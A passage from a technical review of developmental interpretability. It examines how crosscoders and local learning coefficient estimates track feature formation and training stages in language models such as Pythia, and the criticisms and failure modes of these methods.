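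They measured a feature's indirect effect as how much ablating it shifts the log-probabilities from the correct verb towards the wrong one, again estimated from gradients. The relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of the effect there divided by the sum of its sizes at all three checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These shares show when a feature mattered most but not how much it mattered, so the team first selected the features with the largest effects.

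| Feature in Pythia fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model's features can keep changing after its accuracy levels off. Pythia's accuracy was above 90 per cent by 4 billion training tokens and changed little afterwards. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of the two. Detectors for particular tokens became less influential, while detectors for grammatical groups became more influential. OLMo also developed more abstract features after its accuracy had mostly levelled off. In BLOOM, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese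 overlapped more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from punctuation.

This is the best evidence for following features, because accuracy tests would have missed these changes. It has two weaknesses. The researchers labelled most of the features themselves, and their crosscoder's dictionary captured the final Pythia model least well. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 nats at the first checkpoint, 0.16 at the second and 0.54 at the last, so the dictionary leaves out a considerable part of what the mature model does.

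### Present in the activations or used in the prediction

A feature can be present before the model relies on it. Bayazit and colleagues tested this by ablating each task's ten most important features one at a time and comparing the damage at pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia, the relative damage had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect but only 0.787 with the relative decoder norm, so the norm is a less reliable guide to when a feature matters.

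In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in seven models at eight checkpoints each. They split the activations into candidate components using four standard methods. They then looked for sparse masks, which give each component a weight between 0 and 1, and ran the model on new text with the masked activations in place of the original ones.

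Masks chosen to reproduce the activations kept 73 per cent of the total possible weight, while masks chosen to preserve the model's predictions kept only 6.6 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The predictions hardly changed even though the activations produced by the prediction-preserving masks were barely closer to the real ones, by squared error, than a constant average. Since crosscoders learn by reconstructing activations, many of their features may describe variation that has little effect on the output.

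The study found no timetable common to all the models. In the Pythia models, masking disturbed the predictions more at later checkpoints, while in EuroBERT-210M, a multilingual model, it disturbed them less. Bernas and colleagues did not follow individual concepts or determine when any first became sufficient, so their results cannot confirm the dates from crosscoders.

### The output layer has its own development

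Behaviour can also give the wrong date for a concept because the last step of the model is still being learned. This step, which He and colleagues call the readout, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is h · w, where h is the model's final hidden state and w is the token's row. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

A better answer may therefore come from a change in the hidden state, in the readout, or in both.

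They trained crosscoders on the rows of the readout instead of on activations, which requires only the saved weights and no text. In Pythia models of three sizes, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, close to when most of the features in Ge and colleagues' study began to form. OLMo-2-7B also had an early peak, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance. By step 1,000 in the smallest Pythia model, probes could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, from the readout rows.

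By step 512, a probe on the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-weight model could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same hidden states, which suggests that the hidden states also had to change before the model could use the information.

To test whether the readout's learning rate affects these dates, the team trained small models that differed only in that rate. The median readout feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate. When the readout learned faster, the models' answers caught up sooner with what probes could find. Final losses differed by less than 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, in a model with 31 million weights, but the result shows that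 a date based on behaviour can change with little effect on the finished model.

The relative indirect effect depends on the model's outputs, so this affects it too. The Pythia triplet in *Crosscoding Through Time* starts at about step 500, just as the readout begins to reorganise, so a feature with almost no effect at that step may already have existed.

### Forced and missed matches

A shared dictionary can mistakenly give two different concepts the same index, which makes one of them look older than it is. It can also give one concept two indices, so that one concept seems to disappear and another seems to form.

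Ge and colleagues answer the first worry by pointing to the reconstruction error. Unrelated concepts fire on different tokens, so if they shared an index, one would fire in the wrong places and add noise to the reconstruction. This argument is convincing for unrelated concepts but weaker for overlapping ones. If an early model detects the ending "-ers" and a later one detects plural nouns for people, both respond to "teachers", and a shared feature could reconstruct each of them fairly well.

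Missed matches are the better-documented problem. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after chat training. With the simple penalty described above, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model. Most were at least partly present in the original model, and the method missed them there for two reasons.

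The first is shrinkage. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a feature fires with strength 1, contributing a vector of length 0.04 to the activations. Leaving the feature out adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the error, while including it adds 0.004 to the penalty, so the crosscoder sets the feature's decoder vector to zero even though the feature is present.

The second reason is decoupling. Suppose a concept fires with strength 1 and has a decoder of length 1 in both models. One shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, each with a decoder in only one model, also have a total penalty of 2. The crosscoder's penalty therefore doesn't favor one shared feature over two separate ones.

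Minder and colleagues detect features wrongly identified as new by testing how well each one, multiplied by the best single factor, explains the original model's activations. They also recommend BatchTopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features per batch, so representing a concept with two features takes up two places where one would do. BatchTopK removed most of the errors in their experiments. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which also compare different models, use BatchTopK too.

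Both problems can affect studies of training. Bayazit and colleagues used the simple penalty. The relative indirect effect cannot correct for decoupling, because a feature without a decoder at a checkpoint has no effect there. The "woman" feature, which mattered at 1 and 286 billion tokens but much less at 4 billion, may be an example of a missed match. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, but it also adds up over checkpoints, so it is the same whether a concept has one index or several. They rely instead on the dictionary's limited size to discourage duplicates.

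That protection weakens as dictionaries grow. In the largest, Ge and colleagues found three features that fired on long repeated passages, each during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries divided this concept into more features, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. They argue that such splitting is rare, mostly affects features that fire very often, and may reflect small but real changes in when the concept fires.

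The choice of checkpoints also affects how features are classified. In the billion-weight Pythia model, He and colleagues classified 24 per cent of readout features as peaking early and then decaying. When they trained a new dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 per cent. Leaving those checkpoints out of the measurement does not explain the drop, since the original features still gave about 25 per cent when measured only by their norms from step 256 onwards.

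Users of crosscoders can fairly reply that the alternatives are no more reliable. He and colleagues also fitted an ordinary sparse autoencoder to the final readout of the smallest Pythia model and applied it to earlier checkpoints. It reconstructed the final readout well but failed on the early ones, so a dictionary trained on a finished model cannot simply be reused to study earlier stages of training. Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint avoids that failure but brings back the problem of matching features across dictionaries.

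Missed matches are more likely than forced matches between unrelated concepts, because the reconstruction error discourages forced matches but the penalties in both activation studies don't discourage missed ones. A feature that keeps its index while its direction turns is therefore better evidence of change than a feature that suddenly appears or vanishes. Researchers should test whether a probe can find a concept at the previous checkpoint before treating its sudden appearance as the formation of a new concept.

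## The case against reading stages off the loss geometry

A crosscoder can make a feature seem to appear suddenly even though the model already had it. Sceptics similarly worry that the number and timing of the stages in an LLC curve may depend partly on the method used to find them. They also question the theory behind that method.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner changes as it sees more data, but developers train models by gradient descent. In a comment quoted in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed dividing training at LLC plateaus, distinguishes two senses of "phase transition". A Bayesian transition is a jump in the posterior of the kind the free energy formula describes. A dynamical transition is a sudden drop in the loss during training,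 and Murfet knows of no agreed formal definition for it.

Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) attacked the theory on other grounds but rejected the objection that it models Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. Skalse argued that gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling from all the weight settings that fit the training data, so a Bayesian model is good enough. Murfet replied in the comments that the two probably differ more than that. Another commenter noted that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples instead of learning the general rule, and argued that explaining this requires distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian sampling. Skalse answered that a Bayesian learner also gives the memorising solution some probability, and asked whether that solution occurs much more or less often than the theory predicts.

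Defenders of the theory mostly rely on experiments. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) treats the Bayesian learner as an idealised model of gradient descent and says researchers then check its predictions on real networks. He concedes that this leaves "some kind of gap". The clearest check is the toy model with polygon solutions, where six of the eight transitions under SGD had a Bayesian counterpart. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chen and colleagues note that every transition they saw under SGD lowered the loss and raised the LLC, and for such a pair of solutions the two main terms of the free energy formula almost always give a crossing at some sample size. The consistent rise in the LLC is more informative, because gradient descent did not have to produce it.

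Skalse objects more strongly to the limit of infinite data. We already know from classical statistics that any reasonable learner generalises well with enough examples, so the puzzle is why neural networks do so with relatively few. The claim that the most degenerate weights come to dominate the posterior also requires an analytic loss, one that a power series describes near every point. Skalse's counterexample is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. The origin is its most degenerate point, but weights wandering at random through the low-loss region would spend most of their time elsewhere. Many networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so their losses are not analytic either.

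Murfet replied that only experiments can show whether the limit is a good guide, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well on the toy model's small samples. But that model had 18 weights, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in large networks with finite data, the approximation error could grow exponentially with something like the number of weights. Murfet also considers it an open question whether the formula is useful for language models.

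### Drift towards degenerate weights

A mathematical result from August 2026 narrows the gap between the theory and training. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies a continuous version of noisy gradient descent on a fixed dataset, rather than a posterior that changes as data arrive. The weights start in the set where the loss is zero. Noise of equal strength in every direction keeps them moving, and the gradient pulls them back whenever they leave the set. When the learning rate is very small, they stay close to the set, and Larsson works out where they drift along it.

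The loss function x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, it rises as y² near the x-axis, where the LLC is 1/2, and as x⁴ near the y-axis, where the LLC is 1/4. If the weights start on the x-axis, noise keeps them slightly off it, and the slope of the loss pushes them towards the origin, where the valley is wider. On average they drift inwards at a rate of 2/x, so they speed up as they get closer. Once they reach the origin, they move onto the y-axis and stay there. The LLC has then halved, although the loss stayed close to zero throughout.

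Larsson's general result suggests that the weights always drift towards a lower LLC or, at equal LLC, towards a higher multiplicity. On the loss x²y², they would get stuck at the origin. Skalse had expected something like this, noting that an analytic approximation of min(|x|, |y|) would be flatter around the origin, which would make the origin hard to leave.

This is a separate reason to expect noisy gradient descent to favour degenerate solutions, but the result assumes noise that is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of ordinary SGD, and it does not cover ReLU networks. Larsson derives the likely limiting behaviour without proving that the process converges to it. The result also applies to a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's theory describes what happens as the dataset grows.

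The biggest limitation of Larsson's account as an explanation of stages is that the weights start at a minimum of the loss, from which the local learning coefficient (LLC) can only fall. The LLC rose in most of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found. In the stages where it fell, the loss fell too, so drift among weights of equal loss can explain at most part of what happened.

### A low coefficient without a simple function

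Skalse's main objection makes the same point as the lookup-table example of Lau and colleagues, that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. The coefficient depends on how the model turns weights into functions. Skalse's own example is a model with 15 weights that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the only training point is (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would choose the constant function, 1. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the weights can move in more directions without changing that function. Training would then favor x⁴, even though it is the least plausible of the five.

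The learner does lean towards x⁴, but not because of the LLC. The LLC of a function measures how the loss, averaged over many values of x, rises as the weights move away from ones that produce that function, when that function is the truth. Up to constant factors, this loss is the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients, and each coefficient has its own weights. A coefficient that should be 1 contributes 1/2 to the LLC. A coefficient that should be 0 and is a product of k weights also contributes 1/2, with a multiplicity of up to k, because its squared error behaves like x²y² extended to k variables.

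Every polynomial in this model therefore has an LLC of 5/2, and only the multiplicity varies. The weights that come within ε of x⁴ occupy a larger volume than those that come within ε of the constant, but the ratio of the two volumes grows only as the fourth power of log 1/ε.

A small change to the model illustrates Skalse's point properly. Replacing each product with a power of a single weight gives f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵. A coefficient that should be 0 now contributes less to the LLC the higher the power of its weight.

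| Function | LLC, original model | Highest multiplicity, original model | LLC, model with powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 2.5 | 11 | 1.14 |
| x³ | 2.5 | 10 | 1.39 |
| x² | 2.5 | 9 | 1.48 |
| x | 2.5 | 8 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.54 |

Murfet did not work out which of Skalse's functions had the lower coefficient but accepted the general point. He said the LLC depends on the particular model, unlike the length of the shortest program that computes the function. He then separated two questions about generalisation. Singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, but it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was the criticism, and Murfet conceded that some people at a meeting in Berkeley had wrongly thought the theory answered both questions.

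Skalse charged that the theory ignores the map from weights to functions. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the learning coefficient is calculated from that map, together with the prior and the true distribution. Forré is right, as the table shows, because the two models express many of the same functions with different LLCs. But this also supports Skalse's main objection, since a number that depends on the map cannot measure the simplicity of the function alone.

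Another commenter thought the polynomial example was unrepresentative. A ReLU network can compute a function made of straight pieces, and when two neighbouring pieces line up, the boundary between them can move without changing the function. Simpler functions would therefore tend to leave the weights more freedom. Skalse agreed that low coefficients almost certainly go with simplicity in neural networks, but pointed out that this is an extra assumption that the theory does not prove.

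Developmental interpretability depends on the claim that changes in the LLC mark changes in a model's structure, not on an explanation of generalisation. Skalse's objection does little to weaken that claim, because the architecture, and therefore the map from weights to functions, stays the same throughout a training run. A difference in LLC between two checkpoints cannot come from a change of map. Skalse expected the theory to be useful for studying phase shifts, and Murfet saw its value mainly there.

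The examples limit what a researcher can infer from the curve. The three stages in which the LLC fell need separate evidence before anyone calls them compression. The LLC can fall without any change in what the model does on its training data, as in Larsson's example. A steady LLC also does not show that the structure stayed the same. If Skalse's original model switched from x⁴ to the constant, its LLC would be 5/2 before and after, even though the two solutions are completely different.

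### How many stages there are

The number of boundaries depends on the procedure's settings, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of time scale matters most at the four boundaries where the LLC only slows down, because it can determine whether the slowdown counts as a plateau.

Suppose the LLC's growth slows to 0.002 per step at step 1,000 and to 0.0005 per step at step 10,000. The later pause is flatter per step, but the earlier one is flatter against the natural logarithm of the step, where the slopes are 2 and 5. A tolerance of 3 on the logarithmic slope would keep only the earlier pause.

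Hoogland and colleagues can reply that the stages recur. In five language-model runs with different random seeds, the LLC curves showed stages LM1 to LM4 every time, and chance fluctuations would not repeat so consistently. But repeating a run with a new seed tests for chance but not for the effect of the settings. The runs also differed at the end of training, where LM5 divided further in three of the five.

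*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) is a cautionary example, though the study did not use the LLC. The researchers tried to determine when the set of neurons responsible for each of 169 programming constructs settled, but their measure depended heavily on how far apart the compared checkpoints were. On a short branch at the end of training, nearly every value was above the threshold from the start, so all 169 constructs appeared to settle at the first checkpoint. The researchers then changed the rule to require at least one earlier checkpoint below the threshold.

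Training may also include far more transitions than any short list of stages. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that a smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden drops. For example, if ten skills form one after another, each lowering the average loss by 0.1 nats over 100 steps, the average loss falls almost steadily for 1,000 steps.

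To find such drops, they developed POLCA, which splits each change in the loss by example and by direction in weight space. An example's share for one direction is roughly the slope of its loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. They used the directions of highest curvature at successive checkpoints, kept a running total of each token's loss changes along each direction, and grouped tokens whose totals followed similar curves.

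They first tried this on a transformer with nine million weights that adds three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions but did not pick out sums that involve carrying a 1. At most 51 per cent of the tokens in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best POLCA group. The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000, but 35.5 per cent of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after that, while none of the ordinary-loss groups did. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

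Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the figure of 35.5 per cent may include gradual changes. Their results also depend on the chosen directions, and they regard the best choice as an open question. They calculated losses every 20 steps, which might take too much compute for a large model.

These results are evidence against a short list of stages, but they don't rule out stages altogether. If Kangaslahti and colleagues are right, training contains more transitions than the loss curve shows, which is close to what the founders of developmental interpretability hoped. But the founders also warned that their programme might fail if transitions happened almost constantly, because a few boundaries would then reveal little about most of what the model learned. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large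 changes to produce plateaus, so they do not claim that their list is complete. The absence of a boundary is therefore weak evidence that a particular concept stayed the same.

### Jumps that come from the measure

A change can also look sudden because of how researchers score it. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about "emergent abilities", tasks that small language models fail and larger ones suddenly manage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they found that accuracy jumped as models grew while the underlying token probabilities improved smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent.

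Their argument concerned models of different sizes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) had already found that models can learn a task gradually during training even when performance on it jumps as models get larger, so a jump between sizes is not evidence of a jump during training.

A smooth score can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives each option a quarter gets a better score, 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025)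 objects that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities when the metric changes.

An LLC curve avoids the original form of the problem because the estimator uses the average loss, which is continuous, instead of marking answers right or wrong. It also requires no choice of task. But marking stage boundaries still involves a threshold, and so, in effect, does the estimate itself. In the earlier quadratic example, a direction counts fully only when nβ times its curvature is much larger than the localisation strength γ. Suppose the curvature of one direction grows tenfold in each of four equal periods of training.

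| nβ × curvature | Estimate, γ = 100 | Estimate, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.455 |
| 1,000 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

The curvature grows at a constant rate, but the estimate rises quickly and then levels off, as if a transition had finished. With γ = 10, the same rise comes one period earlier. If many directions steepened together, the LLC curve could show a plateau whose timing depended on the sampling settings, even though the degeneracy of the loss had not changed.

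It is unclear how much this matters in transformers, but researchers could find out by re-estimating the whole curve with several values of γ and β. If a boundary moves when only these settings change, its position partly reflects the estimator. If it stays at the same training step over a wide range of settings, this effect is unlikely to have produced it.

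## Whether the estimates track independently known circuits

A stage boundary that does not move when the sampling settings change could still be unrelated to any mechanism in the model. To check the estimates, researchers can compare them with exact LLC values, which mathematicians have derived for some simple networks. In a language model, they can compare the estimates with a circuit identified by other means.

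### Accuracy where the true value is known

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no non-linear step in between. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss is still degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product. For example, with two layers of one weight each and a target of zero, the loss is x²y², whose minima form a cross.

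Different perfect solutions of the same network can have different LLCs. Lau and colleagues had also used deep linear networks, but they compared their estimates with the lowest LLC of any solution, which is only a lower bound for the solution they were testing. Hitchcock and Hoogland used newer mathematical results to generate solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. They could do this in networks with up to about 100 million weights for the most degenerate solutions, but stopped at about 10,000 for more typical ones because the calculation is much harder.

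They also explain why no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges here. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two layers the gradient already grows as the cube of the distance.

A one-weight example shows the problem. Suppose the loss is w⁴ and each update subtracts 0.01w³. From w = 10 the chain steps to 0, but from w = 20 it overshoots to −60, and then to 2,100. Once w is beyond about 14 in either direction, every step takes the chain further from 0. A smaller step size raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, and the noise will eventually carry a chain past any threshold. The localisation cannot prevent this either, because its pull grows only in proportion to distance.

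In practice the chains are short and start at the solution, so many of them never get that far. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers and found that each gave the right LLC on average at some step size. But with plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The best sampler was SGLD with RMSProp, which rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the correct order.

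Plain SGLD also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, though it was accurate at typical ones. Comparing two checkpoints on an LLC curve under the same settings is reliable only if the error is similar at both. If the sampler behaves the same way in transformers, the LLC of a model that is becoming more degenerate will seem to fall more than it does.

Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of individual attention heads through the training of a four-layer transformer without MLPs. The true values are unknown, so they could only check whether repeated estimates agreed. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD, which Hoogland and colleagues used to find their stages, did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed outright, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

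### Noise, baselines and tuning

The standard estimator uses the loss at the checkpoint as its baseline, which makes little sense away from a minimum. An alternative proposed in 2019 needs no baseline and instead uses the variance of the loss among the samples, multiplied by (nβ)². Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, found that differences between data batches add to this variance in practice, because researchers usually evaluate each sample on a small random batch.

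The multiplication greatly amplifies this noise. In one of Cai's tests the loss is x², so the true LLC is 1/2, and nβ is 10,000. Each evaluation has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, and Cai averages 64 evaluations per sample. The noise adds 10⁸ × 0.002² / 64 = 6.25 to the estimate, which came out at 6.83. Cai estimates the noise from the spread among repeated evaluations of the same sample and subtracts it. The corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size. This method corrects only the noise in measuring the loss, not the noise in the gradients that drive the chain.

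Cai then trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and calculated several statistics from the same SGLD chains. The table gives the averages.

| Statistic, scaled by nβ or (nβ)² | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss minus loss at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss minus lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
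| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The first of these curves rises throughout, the second and third fall throughout, and the last falls and then rises. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. The late rise in the corrected variance appeared in all five networks, but it disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss that changes linearly with the weights. It may therefore reflect the slope of the loss rather than its degeneracy. A direction in which the loss slopes but does not curve contributes +1 to the variance, whereas it contributed −1 to the standard estimate in the earlier example.

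Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, notes that the SGLD estimator also needs tuning for each model, and proposes a measurement that uses no sampling. The method finds a "dead" direction in the weights, which the network has stopped using, then moves the weights a distance t along it and records how the curvature grows. If the loss rises as t^(2k), the curvature grows as t^(2k − 2), and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to the LLC. For example, if the loss is t⁴, the curvature is 12t². This is a line of slope 2 on a log-log plot, so k is 2 and the contribution is 1/4. If the loss is 10t⁴, the line is higher but has the same slope. The method can therefore distinguish a change in degeneracy from a change in steepness, which an LLC curve cannot do.

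Shirodkar measured k in trained deep linear networks with three, four and five layers, where it should equal the number of layers, and obtained 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. In a small vision transformer trained from scratch, the measured values matched those predicted from the type of unit in its MLPs. The method works only where a dead direction has clearly formed, and one deep transformer had none that could be measured. Calculating an LLC for the whole model also requires knowing how the directions combine. The method's natural use would be to check cases such as the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, where normalisation weights collapsed to zero while the LLC fell. However, dead directions show what a network has discarded, so they give little information about a circuit that is forming.

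### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia

Even if an LLC estimate is accurate, changes in it may not correspond to changes in a mechanism. Ji and colleagues note that researchers had applied the estimator to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but only to whole models or to components whose roles had not been independently established. They set out to compare the estimates with independently established roles in Pythia-1B, which has 144 components, with eight attention heads and one MLP in each of its 16 layers.

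Their task was to complete strings of nested brackets. A simple algorithm solves it by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one. After "( [ ] {", the stack holds "(" and "{", so a closing bracket here has to be "}". Because the algorithm is known, researchers can work out the correct value of everything it tracks at every position and look for those values in the model.

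Pythia-1B only partly learns this. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was the right closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of the positions tested. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually valid there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time.

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated every component in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until it had recovered 80 per cent of its preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to propose roles for 26 components. The first layer encodes the current token, and five MLPs and three heads in the next layers update the stack. Five later heads read off which type of bracket is needed, another MLP turns that into a closing bracket, and the last three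 MLPs adjust the final prediction.

They tested this account on new strings. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent when they removed the 24 directions that encode the stack's contents from the eight components that update it. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. When they restricted the outputs of 24 components to the directions named in their account, the model kept 76 per cent of its preference for the right bracket. The circuit is therefore real, but their description of it is incomplete. They found it without using any measure of loss geometry.

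### How far the samples move

To measure the geometry, the team replaced the training loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the model after a change to its weights. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, which removes the problem of estimating an LLC at a point that isn't one. The change also slightly alters what the estimate measures, which is now how tightly the weights are tied to the model's current predictions, whether or not those are correct.

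They varied one component's weights at a time, as in a refined LLC, and kept only changes that preserved the model's behaviour. To count as preserving it, a change had to keep the divergence to at most 0.02 nats, shift the loss by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy by at most two percentage points, and move no group of weights by more than half its typical size.

Ordinary SGLD does not stay within these limits. Each step adds noise with variance η to every weight, so 160 steps with η = 0.00001 spread each weight by about √0.0016 = 0.04. In Pythia-1B, this spread was about three times the typical size of a weight, and with a step size ten times larger it was about seven times. Both settings were standard, with a localisation strength γ of 100, but none of the 48 chains tested at each setting ended inside the limits. Almost all the estimates were negative, because the chains had in effect been fine-tuning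 the model on the test strings. Keeping a chain inside the limits would have required a γ of about 700,000, and the loss would then have almost no influence on where the chain goes.

Ji and colleagues had also run SGLD with much weaker settings on every component and on the whole model at all 154 checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, the whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to an average of 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83.

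An estimate made this way can be just the loss curve upside down. If every checkpoint performs equally badly once its weights have moved, the average loss of the samples is constant, and subtracting the checkpoint's own loss from it gives a curve that rises whenever the loss falls. Across all checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss, mostly because of early training. From step 2,000 onwards, a constant sampled loss explained less than half of the variation in the estimate.

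This result doesn't transfer directly to the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues found their stages, because they chose their settings for that model and the typical size of its weights may be different. An inverted loss curve also can't explain the three stages in which the LLC fell, because the loss was falling too. It could have contributed to the seven stages in which the LLC rose, and nobody has reported how far the samples moved in those runs.

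### Curvature and what lies beyond it

Inside the limits, Ji and colleagues could split the geometry into two parts. If r is the typical size of a random change to the weights, the average divergence is

A·r² + B·r⁴ + smaller terms.

The odd powers cancel because a change and its opposite are equally likely. The first coefficient is half the trace (the summed curvature) of the Fisher matrix, which is the Hessian of the divergence. The quartic coefficient B measures how much faster or slower the divergence rises than it would from curvature alone.

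For a single weight u with a divergence of u²/2 + u⁴, the average is r²/2 + 3r⁴. The quartic part is 6 per cent of the quadratic part when r is 0.1, and six times as large when r is 1. A sampler therefore measures mostly curvature, the quadratic part, when it moves the weights only slightly, and mostly the quartic part when it moves them a long way.

For changes of 2.5 per cent of the typical weight size in Pythia-1B, curvature alone predicted the average divergence to within 0.04 per cent. Ji and colleagues calculated what the LLC estimator would give at much lower temperatures, where it approaches a count of the constrained directions. The quartic part changed that count by about 0.03 per cent. Structure beyond curvature therefore hardly affects the estimate at scales that preserve this model's predictions, although singular learning theory's main argument against the Hessian is that it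 misses such structure.

The trace and the count use the same curvatures in different ways. In the count, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ · h/(h + 1).

| | Curvatures | Fisher trace | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 and 1 | 101 | 0.75 |
| The steep direction gets steeper | 400 and 1 | 401 | 0.75 |
| The gentle direction becomes steep | 100 and 100 | 200 | 0.99 |

The trace of the Hessian responds most when a steep direction becomes steeper, while the count of constrained directions responds when a new direction becomes constrained. This may be why the LLC and the trace moved in opposite directions for part of the regression model's training.

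In Pythia-1B, the count of constrained directions kept growing, about fourfold with each tenfold tightening of the scale, because the model's curvatures range continuously from steep to almost flat. Any such count therefore depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

### What followed the circuit and what did not

The team measured each component's causal effect at each checkpoint as the divergence caused by ablating it. They then tested whether changes in the geometry from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in this effect, after controlling for changes in the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives median rank correlations. The gain measure is the curvature when a component's whole output is scaled up or down.

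| Change in | All 144 components | The 26 in the circuit | The other 118 | All, against the typical component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain measure | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

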